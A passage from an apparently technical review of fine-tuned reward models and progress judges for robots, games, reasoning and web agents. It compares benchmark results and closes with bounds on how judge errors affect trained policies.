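| Training data | Whole benchmark | RoboArena only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (the original Qwen3-VL 4B) | 1.03 | 0.93 |
| Everything | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Without the shortened videos | 1.08 | 0.81 |
| Without any manufactured failures | 1.45 | 0.80 |

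Fine-tuning without the manufactured failures made the judge much worse, probably because every Open X-Embodiment video then had the top score. The judge could learn to score those videos without checking them against their instructions. The problem doesn't appear in the RoboArena column, so a developer who tested only on RoboArena would have missed it.

Relabelling needs a teacher model that already understands the domain well enough to follow the video and tell which instructions it partly satisfies. GPT-4o's captions for the sweeping task also depend on such understanding. Cutting a video short takes less understanding, although Lee and colleagues had a model check those examples as well.

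Researchers can also collect preferences between whole attempts. Robometer, a 4-billion-parameter reward model from 2026, trains on these comparisons as well as progress labels so that it can learn from failed attempts. A person comparing two failures only has to say which got further, without scoring either one. Preferences gave Motif the same advantage, and it may matter more in a domain with no agreed scale.

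### What was new in each test

Held-out tests differ a good deal in what they hold out. In *ProgressLM*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) also varied the camera. They showed the judge a demonstration of the task and one image from another moment, and asked how far the task had progressed. The table compares their judge with two of those above.

| Judge | Training data | New in the test | Before fine-tuning | After |
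| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoboReward 8B | 45,072 scored episodes | Task descriptions | Error of 0.89 on the five-point scale | 0.67 |
| Large Reward Models (progress) | 11 frames per recording, 24 sources | Simulator and tasks | 54.4% success for the trained policy | 58.9% |
| ProgressLM 3B | 45,000 samples | Tasks, and sometimes the camera position | Rank correlation of 0.20 | 0.77 |

RoboReward's test set shares no task descriptions with its training data, but it did not deliberately hold out robots, rooms or cameras. It has 2,831 episodes covering 14 types of robot, and people checked every score. Lee and colleagues compared 22 models, and their 8-billion-parameter judge, RoboReward 8B, had the lowest average error, just ahead of GPT-5 mini at 0.69 points. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained for robotics, had an average error of 0.91. Errors varied widely around these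 averages, and RoboReward 8B was off by 1.39 points on one two-armed robot, more than twice its average error.

They also used the judge to train a real robot arm on two tasks in settings that were new to it. Its success rate at putting a toy monkey on a towel rose from 5 to 50 per cent, compared with 75 per cent when a person gave the rewards. For opening a drawer, it rose from 10 to 80 per cent, compared with 90 per cent. With rewards from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, the arm reached only 10 and 45 per cent respectively. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the smaller gaps could be due to chance, but the judge's gains over the starting policy are too large to be.

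Large Reward Models involved a bigger change, because its test used ManiSkill3, a simulator that was not among the 24 sources. The starting policy succeeded in 55.6 per cent of attempts. Further training on the fine-tuned judge's progress scores raised this to 58.9 per cent, while training on the simulator's own reward raised it to 60.7 per cent. The judge's scores therefore produced most of the improvement that the simulator's reward did, but the improvement was small. Wu and colleagues trained one policy per method, and repeated evaluations of the same policy varied by two or three points.

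The judge's accuracy on held-out frames is less impressive than it first looks. Fine-tuning reduced its average error from 0.378 to 0.302 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the test frames were spread evenly over the eleven labels, as the sampling method suggests, a judge that answered 0.5 every time would have an error of

$$\frac{2\,(0.5+0.4+0.3+0.2+0.1)}{11}\approx 0.27$$

which is lower. Such a judge would be useless as a reward, of course, since it could never tell one frame from another. On attempts by the starting policy in ManiSkill3, the fine-tuned judge ordered about 80 per cent of pairs correctly. The average error is simply a poor measure of what a policy needs.

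The copy trained to recognise a completed task barely improved, from 69.2 to 69.4 per cent accuracy. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the original model already being good at recognising goals. If so, fine-tuning mostly helped the model grade the steps leading up to completion.

The progress judge also scored 60 recorded attempts by real robots at each of four tasks, and the robots then trained on the attempts it rated highly. Average success rose from 34 to 65 per cent with the fine-tuned judge and to 48 per cent with the original model. The original model did slightly better on pulling a tissue from its box, but it cut success at opening a drawer from 47 to 18 per cent, a drop that would have been hard to predict.

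In ProgressLM, a demonstration in the prompt shows the judge what progress looks like in a task, and fine-tuning teaches it how to use demonstrations. The other tests don't separate the two. The judge first finds the step in the demonstration closest to the image it is judging, then decides whether the image comes before or after that step. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to do this on 25,000 worked examples, then used reinforcement learning on 20,000 more. On new tasks, the small model's rank correlation was 0.77, slightly above GPT-5's 0.73.

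With images as the demonstration, ProgressLM's correlation was 0.94 when the demonstration and the image being judged came from the same camera, and 0.89 when the cameras differed. With different cameras, it also refused 12 per cent of the questions that it could have answered. It had been trained to refuse when the demonstration didn't fit the image, which most other models failed to do. With a written list of steps as the demonstration, the correlation was only 0.64. In one task, the robot handles the lid of a pot in both step 1 and step 4, and the judge has to work out from the text that the steps differ in whether the robot has already taken out a pumpkin.

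This design is promising for unfamiliar domains because the prompt includes one recording from the new domain, while the fine-tuning can use familiar tasks where labels are easy to get. But the tests covered robot tasks with a clear order of steps, and Zhang and colleagues warn that the method may not work on tasks where progress goes back and forth.

### Learning to put frames in order

*Rank-Then-Act* (Maksyuta, Bredis and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on what this kind of fine-tuning teaches. The researchers trained one judge on robot video and tested it on a Game Boy puzzle.

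Their method also takes its labels from the clock, but it hides the clock from the judge. A judge that receives frames in order can score well by giving every frame a higher number than the last, without looking at the pictures. So the researchers keep the first frame in place as a starting point and shuffle the rest. The judge describes each shuffled frame and gives it a rank, and the reward for its answer is the Spearman correlation between its ranks and the true order. For $n$ frames without ties, this is

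$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the predicted and the true rank of frame $i$. A perfect order scores 1 and a reversed one −1. If the judge swaps the middle two of four frames, the squared differences add up to 2 and $\rho$ is 0.8. The training algorithm has the judge answer the same question several times and makes the better answers more likely. About two hours on four graphics processors were enough for 200 training steps.

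The finished judge then provides the policy's entire reward. Every 15 steps, it receives the latest frames twice, in shuffled order, and the reward is the average correlation between its rankings and the frames' true order. An agent that heads for the goal produces frames that the judge can sort. In one published example, such an agent earned 0.77, while one that wandered back and forth earned −0.04. The absolute level of the judge's scores doesn't matter, which avoids some of the calibration problems of direct scoring.

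Most of the tests used Catrap, a Game Boy puzzle where some levels require the player to back out of dead ends, and others used the opening of a Kirby game. The judges differed only in the video they had trained on. One trained on 70 YouTube playthroughs of other Game Boy games, one on video of a robot arm in MetaWorld, and one on videos of people assembling sofas. The table gives the success rate of each resulting policy.

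| Judge's training video | Catrap level 2 | Catrap level 4 | Catrap level 6 | Kirby |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 47 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 70 playthroughs of other games | 100 | 47 | 60 | 20 |
| One playthrough of Catrap | 100 | 47 | 60 | 7 |
| Robot arm in MetaWorld | 100 | 87 | 53 | 13 |
| People assembling sofas | 100 | 7 | 20 | 0 |
| No judge, reward for finishing the level | 50 | 7 | 20 | 40 |

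The judge trained on video of a robot arm, which contains no information about Catrap, led to policies about as good as those from the judge trained on Catrap itself. The most natural explanation is that fine-tuning taught the model a general skill of comparing pictures and working out which came first, which it applied to whatever pictures it received. This is useful for anyone who wants to reuse one judge in many domains. It also shows how such experiments can mislead, because one with only the first and third rows would have looked like proof that the judge had learned Catrap.

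Most rows come from three training runs whose results often varied widely, so the gap between 87 and 47 on level 4 may not be real. Level 2 is a weak test because even the untrained judge's policy solved it about half the time. On Kirby, no judge came close to matching the simple reward for reaching the end.

Maksyuta and colleagues also measured directly how well the judges sorted frames from eight Catrap levels. By this measure, the domain did matter. The untrained model's correlation was close to zero on every level. The judge trained on other Game Boy games averaged 0.40, ranging from 0.18 to 0.75. Judges trained on the level in question mostly scored between 0.85 and 0.91. But a judge trained on level 1 scored −0.12 on level 3, where an understanding of Catrap's rules should still have helped, so much of what it had learned was probably specific to the places it had seen.

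In one published failure, a judge trained on another level gave 0.66 to an agent on level 3 that walked left into a dead end. In Kirby, where the background scrolls, a judge trained elsewhere gave only 0.15 to an agent that was clearly advancing. Neither number looks odd on its own, so someone who knows the game would have to watch the clips to spot the errors. This check takes little effort, but it requires the knowledge the judge lacks.

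The reward also depends on the length of the clip. The researchers joined forward and reversed pieces of an expert recording into a loop that made no net progress. When they scored it one second at a time, the total reward kept rising. Clips of three to five seconds mostly avoided this, and longer ones gave a signal close to zero. A developer therefore has to know roughly how long a meaningful step takes in the domain, or try several lengths.

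### The same model, asked differently

If fine-tuning on robot video helps with a puzzle game, some of the ability may already have been in the model. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, show how much a model can hide. They don't fine-tune anything. They give a vision-language model the video up to time $t$ with a statement that it shows a robot completing a certain task, and read off the probability that the next word is "True":

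$$r_t=\log p(\text{True}\mid \text{video up to } t,\ \text{statement})$$

They compared this with GVL, which prompts the model to write a percentage for each of several shuffled frames. The table gives the rank correlation between the scores and the order of the frames. Robometer is the trained reward model described above.

| Method | Model | Open X-Embodiment | Chen and colleagues' own benchmark |
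| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written percentages (GVL) | Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Probability of "True" (TOPReward) | Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Trained reward model | Robometer-4B | 0.84 | 0.86 |

The first two rows use the same model and weights, so the difference comes from how the researchers extracted the answer, not from new knowledge. Chen and colleagues suspect that open models follow the video well enough but are bad at expressing progress as a number. ProgressLM's results fit this explanation. Most models that hadn't been fine-tuned gave written estimates clustered at a few values, such as 0, 50 or 100 per cent, whereas estimates after fine-tuning were spread smoothly.

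The unadapted models in RoboReward, Large Reward Models and ProgressLM all had to write their answers as text, so some of the gain from fine-tuning in each case may have come from learning to use the scoring scale. This weakens much of the evidence for fine-tuning. A fairer comparison would read the unadapted model's probabilities first and then measure what fine-tuning adds.

However, the correlations come from successful recordings, where any score that rises with time does well. TOPReward also passes the model a longer video at each step, which can reveal how much time has passed. GVL removes this cue by shuffling the frames. Chen and colleagues recognise that sorting frames doesn't prove that a score depends on the task. They also scored each video against instructions for other tasks, and report that the instruction affected the scores and that elapsed time alone didn't explain them.

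TOPReward fared worse when Wu and colleagues used it to train policies in ManiSkill3. Success started at 55.6 per cent and fell to 51.1 with TOPReward and 53.4 with RoboReward, but rose to 57.4 with Robometer and 58.9 with their own judge. The developers of the winning judge ran this comparison, with one training run per method, and they used RoboReward to score moments within an attempt although its developers built it to score whole attempts. Still, TOPReward came last despite being the best at sorting the frames of successful videos. Sorting those frames doesn't test whether a judge can recognise the stalls and near misses that a policy produces in training. Zhang and colleagues make the general point in their survey that an accurate estimate of progress may still be unsuitable for controlling a robot.

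TOPReward also needs access to the model's probabilities in the right form. With Gemini 2.5 Pro it scored 0.43, while asking the model to write a percentage scored 0.57, perhaps because Google's interface forces the question into a chat format.

Another recent system gets progress from a model without fine-tuning by having it write code. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o split a robot task into subtasks and write a function $\Phi(s)$ that computes progress from the simulator's readings. The reward is the change in progress plus a bonus for success:

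$$R_t=\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)+\mathbb{I}(s_{t+1})\,r_{\text{bonus}}$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the new state counts as success and 0 otherwise. By a standard theorem, adding the change in $\Phi$ leaves the best policy the same as it would be with the bonus alone, even if $\Phi$ is wrong. A bad $\Phi$ can still slow learning down. When the researchers paid out $\Phi$ itself instead of its change, the reward kept rising while the success rate fell.

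They tested only the policy on unseen MetaWorld tasks. A policy that had learned to turn on a tap then had to close a drawer or press a button. It lost less of its ability than policies trained in other ways, but most of that advantage disappeared when they stopped giving the policy its current subtask. These results don't show that GPT-4o could judge progress in a domain it hadn't learned. The formula does carry over to unfamiliar domains with a reliable check for success, where it limits the harm a poor judge can do.

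### From a new robot to a new domain

Almost everything new in these tests was visual. The robots, cameras and simulators changed, but the judge still had to recognise familiar concepts, such as a toy on a towel or an open drawer, and its pretraining had covered towels and drawers thoroughly. The instructions were in plain English, and common sense was enough to tell what counted as progress. The tests therefore give fairly strong evidence that fine-tuning can teach a judge to recognise familiar concepts in unfamiliar observations, but little evidence about whether it can make up for missing facts or rules.

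The Game Boy tests seem closer to a new domain, although the pretraining data may have included Catrap and Kirby, since both games are decades old and people have posted playthroughs of them. The judge could also sort the frames without the rules, because in most levels the picture changes steadily as the player advances. That change is misleading where the player has to go back before going forward, as at the dead end on level 3.

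Rank-Then-Act does suggest a better way to measure what a judge learns about a domain. The total gain from fine-tuning on a domain's video splits into two parts:

$$S_{\text{domain}}-S_{\text{none}}=(S_{\text{domain}}-S_{\text{other}})+(S_{\text{other}}-S_{\text{none}})$$

Here $S$ is the policy's success when the judge has trained on video from the domain, on unrelated video, or on no video. Only the first part of the gain could be knowledge of the domain, since the second is general skill. On Catrap's level 6, with video of the robot arm as the unrelated video, the total gain of 56 points splits into 7 for the first part and 49 for the second. On level 4 the first part is negative. None of the other studies above trained a judge on unrelated video, so their gains cannot be split this way.

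Clock labels could still work in a domain that no model knows, provided that experts can be recorded and progress is visible. For example, if a plant filmed a hundred good batches of a new chemical, a judge could learn what the late stages look like without knowing any of the chemistry. But if a batch went wrong in a way the recordings never showed, and still had the colour and thickness of a nearly finished one, the judge would give it a high score. To prevent this, the training data would need to include ruined batches, labelled by someone who could tell when each one went wrong.

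## Reward models fine-tuned for specialist text and software tasks

Researchers who train judges on text can choose which subjects go into the training data, so they can separate domain knowledge from general skill more cleanly than with video. *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) does this for a judge of summaries.

The judge was trained in two stages. In the first, it learned to write two different responses to a request, without labels showing which was better. In the second, it learned from labelled preferences to pick the better of two responses. The second stage always used 5,000 labelled summarisation examples, but the set of 100,000 unlabelled examples in the first stage varied.

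| Unlabelled examples in the first stage | Accuracy on summaries |
| --- | --- |
| None | 56.5% |
| General text with summarisation removed | 67.4% |
| General text | 71.6% |
| Summarisation only | 74.7% |

Guessing would score 50 per cent, so the judge learned very little from the labels alone. Of the 18.2 points between the first and last rows, 10.9 came from training on text without summaries. That leaves 7.3 points for exposure to summaries, or somewhat more if GPT-4o missed some summaries when it filtered the examples.

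However, these judges all started from a Llama 3 model that already followed instructions. Its earlier training, on trillions of tokens, almost certainly included many articles with their summaries, and the filter removed summarisation only from the 100,000 examples that came later. Judging a summary also takes few outside facts, since the judge can check it against the original text. The experiment therefore measures what recent training adds in a domain that earlier training had already covered.

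That prior knowledge may also explain why so few labels were enough. After the full two-stage training, a judge given 3,000 labelled summarisation examples scored 75.6 per cent, compared with 77.8 per cent for one trained on all 92,000.

Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) make a similar comparison in *RM-OPD*. They trained separate copies of a 7-billion-parameter judge on maths, code or safety, and tested each copy on all three.

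| Training subject | Safety | Maths | Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 71.9% | 86.6% | 86.8% |
| Maths | 68.9% | 96.4% | 91.6% |
| Code | 68.0% | 94.0% | 93.4% |
| Safety | 82.2% | 92.6% | 93.8% |

The judge trained on safety did slightly better on code than the judge trained on code. It can't have learned programming from safety comparisons, so it probably became better at using what it already knew about programming. But accuracy on safety fell after training on maths or code. A safety judge has to apply a standard for which requests a model should refuse, which maths problems don't teach.

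### Scoring each step

These judges compare finished answers, but a judge of progress has to score unfinished work. Process reward models do this for reasoning. *VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines one as a function that takes a solution with $k$ steps and returns $k$ numbers between 0 and 1, one for the correctness of each step. An outcome reward model scores only the result. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) points out that every earlier step then gets a reward of zero, which makes it hard to tell which steps deserve the credit.

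A correct step doesn't always bring the goal closer. VersaPRM's labeling instructions allow steps that merely repeat earlier information, and these get the same label as useful ones. *AgentPRM* (2025) describes the opposite problem in web navigation. An agent that wants to post a comment may first have to leave the page to log in, which seems to take it further from its goal. AgentPRM therefore also trains its judge on each action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the agent's average choice in that situation.

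One way to label steps is to give a stronger model the correct final answer and ask it to find the first mistake. Another is to sample continuations. An agent finishes the task many times from the same step, and the step's label is the average result. In *Watch Every Step!* (2024), this is

$$r(s_t,a_t)\approx\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_o(e_i)$$

where $e_i$ is the $i$-th completed attempt and $r_o$ is the reward for its outcome. If 12 of 16 attempts succeed, the step gets 0.75. A third way is to check the step against documents. As *PRO-Step* (2026) notes, a step that uses a retrieved passage needs two checks, one of its logic and one of whether the passage supports it.

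### Process rewards outside mathematics

Most early process reward models were trained on maths, so they are a good test of transfer. Zeng and colleagues used them to choose between several solutions to the same question. They weighted each solution by the score of its worst step, then chose the answer whose solutions had the highest total weight. An answer reached by two solutions with weights of 0.8 and 0.7 (a total of 1.5) would beat one reached by three solutions with weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2 (a total of 0.7).

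With 16 solutions per question, weighting votes by a leading maths judge's scores raised accuracy over ordinary majority voting by 4.80 points in maths, but only 0.34 in philosophy and 0.20 in history. These judges started from language models that had already learned plenty of history, so maths training evidently didn't teach them to use that knowledge when judging.

Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned a judge on 84,098 solutions to 5,750 university-level questions in 14 subjects. In law, weighted voting with this judge improved on majority voting by 7.9 per cent, compared with 1.3 per cent with the maths judge.

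Two further comparisons suggest where the improvement came from. A judge trained on a random mixture of the subjects did better than one trained on the same number of maths examples, even when tested on maths. Both had trained on questions in the same format, so the format alone can't explain the gain. The researchers also started from a Qwen model specialised in maths, which benefited less from the 14-subject data. They attribute this to its weaker general knowledge. The two starting models differed in other ways too, but the result suggests that fine-tuning on labelled steps relies on knowledge from pretraining more than it replaces it.

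The labelling method matters even more for an unfamiliar domain. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters looked for the first bad step in each solution, using definitions of good and bad steps and the correct answer. The researchers checked a sample by hand and agreed with the model on 83 per cent of the solutions in which it found no bad step and 70 per cent of those in which it found one. When they removed both the definitions and the answer, agreement on solutions with no bad step found fell to 7 per cent, though the missing answer may not account for the whole drop. Without this help, even this much larger model was nearly useless as a labeller in subjects that its pretraining had covered.

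The specialist models in finance and medicine use outside knowledge more directly. *Fin-PRM* (2025) trains on 3,000 financial solutions, with labels that combine sampled continuations, a language model's assessment and checks against financial knowledge. It consistently beat general process reward models on two sets of financial questions, CFLUE and FinQA. These results show that the method works as a whole, but not which kind of label supplied the financial knowledge.

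Med-PRM, a medical reward model from 2025, uses retrieved documents. *MedPRMBench* (2026) tests it on clinical reasoning without further training, alongside a Qwen3-8B judge fine-tuned on the benchmark's examples. Both models put a plus or minus after each step, and a step passes if the probability of a plus is at least 0.5. A developer who moved such a judge to another field would need some labelled steps to check whether 0.5 was still a sensible threshold.

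### When the knowledge is in a reference answer

A judge needs much less knowledge if it has the right answer to compare against. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier, a judge that decides whether an answer matches a reference. Their questions came from school maths and from university exams in at least 48 subjects, including medicine, law and civil engineering. Experts wrote the reference answers for the exams.

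Qwen2.5-72B first served as the judge for training a policy. A 7-billion-parameter model was then fine-tuned on 160,000 of the judge's verdicts and used to train new policies.

After fine-tuning, the smaller judge was about as effective for training policies as the larger judge it learned from. On the university questions, policies trained with one of the learning algorithms scored 31.2 per cent with the 7-billion-parameter judge and 30.3 per cent with the 72-billion-parameter one, compared with 15.0 per cent for the untrained policy. On maths, fine-tuning the smaller judge raised the score of policies trained with it from 58.8 to 62.5 per cent, almost the same as the 62.7 per cent with the larger judge. The larger judge also marked the final tests, which could favour policies trained on its verdicts or on a copy of them. But its marks agreed closely with GPT-4o's, so this probably isn't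 a serious problem.

Su, Yu and colleagues also trained policies on two outside datasets. Policies trained with the verifier scored 39.8 per cent on NaturalReasoning and 44.0 per cent on WebInstruct, compared with 29.4 and 33.9 per cent for those trained with a simple rule that looks for the reference in the answer. This shows that the verifier can be used on new questions, but we can't tell whether fine-tuning helped there because they did not run the original 7-billion-parameter model for comparison.

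The verifier had to learn to recognise the same answer in different words, which depends more on language skill than on knowledge of medicine or law. This is useful in an unfamiliar domain, as long as experts can write an answer to every training problem. But the verifier checks only the last line of a solution, so it can't distinguish a promising attempt from a hopeless one if both end in the wrong answer.

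### When the judge can look things up

*OPENREWARD* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) trains a judge to search for evidence before choosing between two long answers. The judge calls a search tool, reads the result, and either searches again or decides. In training, it receives a reward for choosing correctly and an extra reward if it also used suitable tools.

Hu and colleagues made more than 27,000 training pairs from Wikipedia, scientific papers and medical texts. To make each pair, a language model reads a document, writes a question about it, and answers the question twice, once with the document and once without. The answer written with the document counts as the better one.

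The 7-billion-parameter judge chose correctly in 91.3 per cent of new pairs from these sources. Search alone raised Claude Opus 4.1's score only from 58.3 to 63.2 per cent. Fine-tuning without search, on the same training pairs as the first judge, raised the score of RM-R1, another 7-billion-parameter judge, from 54.2 to 68.0 per cent. The two trained judges had different starting points, but the results suggest that learning how to use evidence matters as much as having access to it.

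The 91.3 per cent may overstate how well the judge checks facts. All the answers labelled better came from a model that had been given the document, and such answers may have a recognisable style. DeepSeek-V3.1, prompted without tools, picked the medical answer labelled better only 33 per cent of the time, well below chance. The answers written without a document may have been more polished but wrong, or some may have been better, which would make the automatic labels wrong. On two public benchmarks with other kinds of questions, the judge averaged 78.5 per cent, about the same as a rival trained on 420,000 examples, so the judge had learned more than the style of its own training pairs.

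### Agents in tasks the judge has not trained on

The software tasks are closer to games, because an agent acts over many steps and the environment can check the result. *AgentRM* (Xia, Fan and colleagues, 2025) trained a judge on WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld, the simulated shop, household and laboratory that Liu and colleagues also used. An agent tried several continuations from each situation, and the judge, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, learned to predict their average final score.

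They then used the judge on unfamiliar tasks to choose the best of five attempts by an agent they hadn't fine-tuned. The figures are average scores out of 100.

| Unseen task | One attempt, no judge | Best of five, untrained judge | Best of five, fine-tuned judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BabyAI | 52.1 | 58.3 | 70.6 |
| Jericho | 22.5 | 20.3 | 30.0 |
| PDDL | 37.7 | 22.9 | 33.3 |
| Maze | 52.0 | 72.0 | 80.0 |
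| Tool query | 76.1 | 83.1 | 82.1 |
| Tool operation | 41.6 | 41.9 | 43.9 |

The last two columns give the fairest comparison, because both judges chose from five attempts. Fine-tuning helped on five of the six tasks. On PDDL, a set of planning problems, a single attempt with no judge still did better. Xia and colleagues note that BabyAI resembles two of the training environments, which may explain its large gain. Fine-tuning on about 4,000 situations raised the average over all nine tasks from 52.1 to 57.6, and fine-tuning on the full set raised it to 61.5.

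The researchers also trained judges on one environment at a time. The judge trained only on the online shop raised scores in the science laboratory by 16.3 points, while the judge trained on the laboratory itself raised them by 14.4. Since online shopping doesn't teach chemistry, the first judge must have learned something more general, perhaps how to recognise an agent that is stuck or repeating itself. Similarly, the robot-video judge worked on a Game Boy puzzle.

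Training the agent itself on the shop cut its laboratory score by 44.4 points. This suggests that judging transfers more easily than acting, and it is better evidence than the PaliGemma experiment because the judges here were trained on judgements. But Xia and colleagues used their judge only to choose between attempts, not to train a policy.

### Checklists for web pages

Websites add a difficulty because an agent often can't undo its actions. *Web-Shepherd* (2025) trains judges with 3 to 8 billion parameters to score a web agent's actions. According to *WebOperator* (2025), which adopts the method, a model first turns the instruction and the opening page into a checklist of subgoals. Before the agent acts, the judge scores each possible action by how much it would help complete the checklist.

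Web-Shepherd's benchmark gives the judge five actions at each step, one of which is the preferred action. It measures how often the judge ranks that action first, and the share of tasks in which it does so at every step. The second measure is much stricter. If its errors were independent, a judge that is right 90 per cent of the time would judge every step of a ten-step task correctly in only about 35 per cent of cases ($0.9^{10}\approx0.35$).

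Checklists work well if the model writing them can guess the steps, as it probably can for a shopping site. But a hospital's ordering system might require a second signature that the opening page doesn't mention, and a checklist without that item would give the agent no credit for requesting the signature. The developer could put the system's manual in the model's prompt.

*TGPO* (2025) calculates part of its reward from records instead. It combines an agent's attempts into a tree and rewards each state with

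$$R=\frac{L_{\min}}{d_{\text{taken}}+d_{\text{left}}}$$

where $L_{\min}$ is the length of the shortest route to the goal, $d_{\text{taken}}$ is the number of steps so far, and $d_{\text{left}}$ is the smallest number still needed. If the shortest route has five steps and the agent has taken four with three to go, the reward is $5/7\approx0.71$. No model has to understand the website for this part. But every state on the shortest route scores 1, including the start, so the formula measures whether the agent has wasted steps rather than how far it has come. A separate reward in TGPO uses a vision-language model to check that each action changed the page as expected. *OpAgent* (2026) goes further and asks such a model whether each step made progress, as one branch of a decision tree of rules.

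### Written lists of mistakes

A judge can also learn from a domain's data without fine-tuning. In *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling*, Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2026) leave the judge's weights unchanged and give it a rubric, which is a list of mistakes to look for.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet compiled a list of mistakes from wrong solutions paired with the correct answers. For each mistake, it wrote a description, an explanation of how to spot it, and a keyword. To assess a new solution, the judge picks the relevant keywords and checks only for the mistakes filed under them. If it finds any, it marks the solution as wrong. This made Claude better at finding wrong solutions in maths, programming and chemical engineering, with accuracy gains of up to 11.6 per cent.

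The researchers then used rubrics to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, with a cheaper model, Amazon Nova Lite, as the judge. Each rubric came from 200 wrong solutions. Training raised the Qwen model's accuracy on maths problems from 5.5 per cent to 10.5 per cent with the plain judge, 15.2 per cent with the rubric and 16.1 per cent with a program that checked every answer. Of 80 real software issues, the model solved none with the plain judge and two (2.5 per cent) with the rubric. The share of patches that ran without an error rose from 2.5 to 20 per cent.

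The maths result is impressive for 200 known answers, since the checking program needed about 1,400. But the saving is smaller than it sounds, because the policy had already trained on 1,600 worked solutions. The best result also needed a penalty for very short solutions. For every method, the researchers reported the highest score reached on the test problems at any point during training, which makes all the figures somewhat optimistic.

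A rubric, like the laws that a language model inferred from play in Crafter, puts domain knowledge into a prompt, where an expert can read and correct it. A chemical engineer could review a rubric of a few hundred mistakes in a day or two, but couldn't inspect a fine-tuned model's weights. But the rubric lists only mistakes that a model has already made.

### Which labels need someone who knows the domain

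All these methods get their labels from somewhere, and most rely on a person or model that already understands the field.

| Source of the labels | Example | What it relies on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A correct answer and a model that finds the first error | Zeng and colleagues | People who know the answers, and a model that can follow the reasoning |
| Verdicts on matches with a reference | Su, Yu and colleagues | Experts who write a reference for every problem |
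| Wrong solutions with correct answers | Weir and colleagues | A smaller set of answers, and a strong model that can explain the errors |
| Answers written with and without a document | Hu and colleagues | Accurate documents, and a model that can read them |
| Sampled continuations | Xia and colleagues | A reliable check of the result, and an agent that sometimes succeeds |

Sampled continuations come closest to doing without an expert, because the environment decides what counts as success. But an agent that doesn't know the domain may hardly ever succeed. If each attempt from a step has probability $p$ of success, the chance that at least one of $N$ attempts succeeds is

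$$1-(1-p)^N$$

With $p=0.01$ and $N=16$, this is about 0.15, so about 85 per cent of such steps would get a label of zero, the same as a step from which success was impossible. Xia and colleagues avoided this problem by first training their agent on about 3,100 expert demonstrations, so expert knowledge came in through the agent rather than the labels. The method also needs an environment that can restart from the middle of a task. A simulator can do this, but a chemical batch can't go back to an earlier stage.

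Unusually, document-based labels should become more reliable as the domain becomes less familiar to the model. If the model already knows a subject, its answer without the document may be just as good as its answer with it, so the label is little better than chance. If the subject was missing from its pretraining data, the answer without the document will usually be worse. However, these labels compare finished answers, while a judge of progress needs comparisons between unfinished ones. A developer could use the documents to check each step instead, but someone would still have to decide which of two correct steps makes more progress toward the goal.

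## How a judge's errors reach the trained policy, in theory

A judge trained on any of these labels will still make some mistakes, and how much they harm the policy depends on which situations the judge gets wrong. Reinforcement learning moves a policy towards whatever the judge scores highly, which includes both real progress and situations that the judge overrates. Most of the evidence so far measures judges' average performance on test data, which in theory guarantees very little about the policy.

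### When every error is small

Suppose the learned reward $\hat R$ is never more than $e$ away from the true reward $R$, whatever the state and action. For any one policy, the two rewards differ by at most $e$ at each step, and step $t$ counts for $\gamma^t$, so the policy's totals under the two rewards satisfy

$$|\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)|\le\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t e=\frac{e}{1-\gamma}$$

*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) takes the same step for a reward learned from preferences.

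Now let $\pi^*$ be the best policy under the true reward and $\hat\pi$ the best under the learned one. Training on the learned reward loses

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)=\big[J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\pi^*)\big]+\big[\hat J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\hat\pi)\big]+\big[\hat J(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\big]$$

The middle bracket can't be positive, because $\hat\pi$ is the best policy under the learned reward. The other two are at most $e/(1-\gamma)$ each, so the loss is at most $2e/(1-\gamma)$. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the highest possible total is 100. With $e=0.05$, the loss is at most 10.

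This bound is less reassuring when the true reward is rare. If the environment gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and then ends the task, no policy can get a total reward above 1, so a guarantee of losing at most 10 rules nothing out. The error would have to stay below 0.005 for the bound to be informative.

The derivation also assumes that training finds the best policy for the learned reward and takes place in the real environment. Stanford's *CS234 ProblemSession1 Solutions* give a version for an inaccurate simulator, called the simulation lemma. If values lie between 0 and 1 and the simulator's transition probabilities are off by at most $\varepsilon_2$ in total, the gap for a single policy grows from $e/(1-\gamma)$ to $(e+\gamma\varepsilon_2)/(1-\gamma)$. *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* similarly shows that small errors in estimates of long-run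 value can't make a policy that always picks the action with the highest estimate arbitrarily bad.

All these results depend on the largest error, which a test on sampled data can't measure. In an unfamiliar domain, that error is probably in a situation that the judge models poorly and the test data omit.

### When only the average error is small

The guarantee no longer holds if the error is small only on average. Suppose a policy chooses once among three options, and the judge scores two of them perfectly.

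| Option | True reward | Share of the data | Judge's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 60% | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | 39.5% | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 0.5% | 2 |

The judge's mean error is $0.005\times2=0.01$. Yet a policy that maximises its score always picks C, the worst option, and earns nothing.

Other common measures would not reveal the problem either. If we draw pairs of different options from this data, the judge ranks 98 per cent of them correctly, and its scores correlate at 0.85 with the true rewards. A developer who checked 100 random examples would have a 61 per cent chance of never seeing C.

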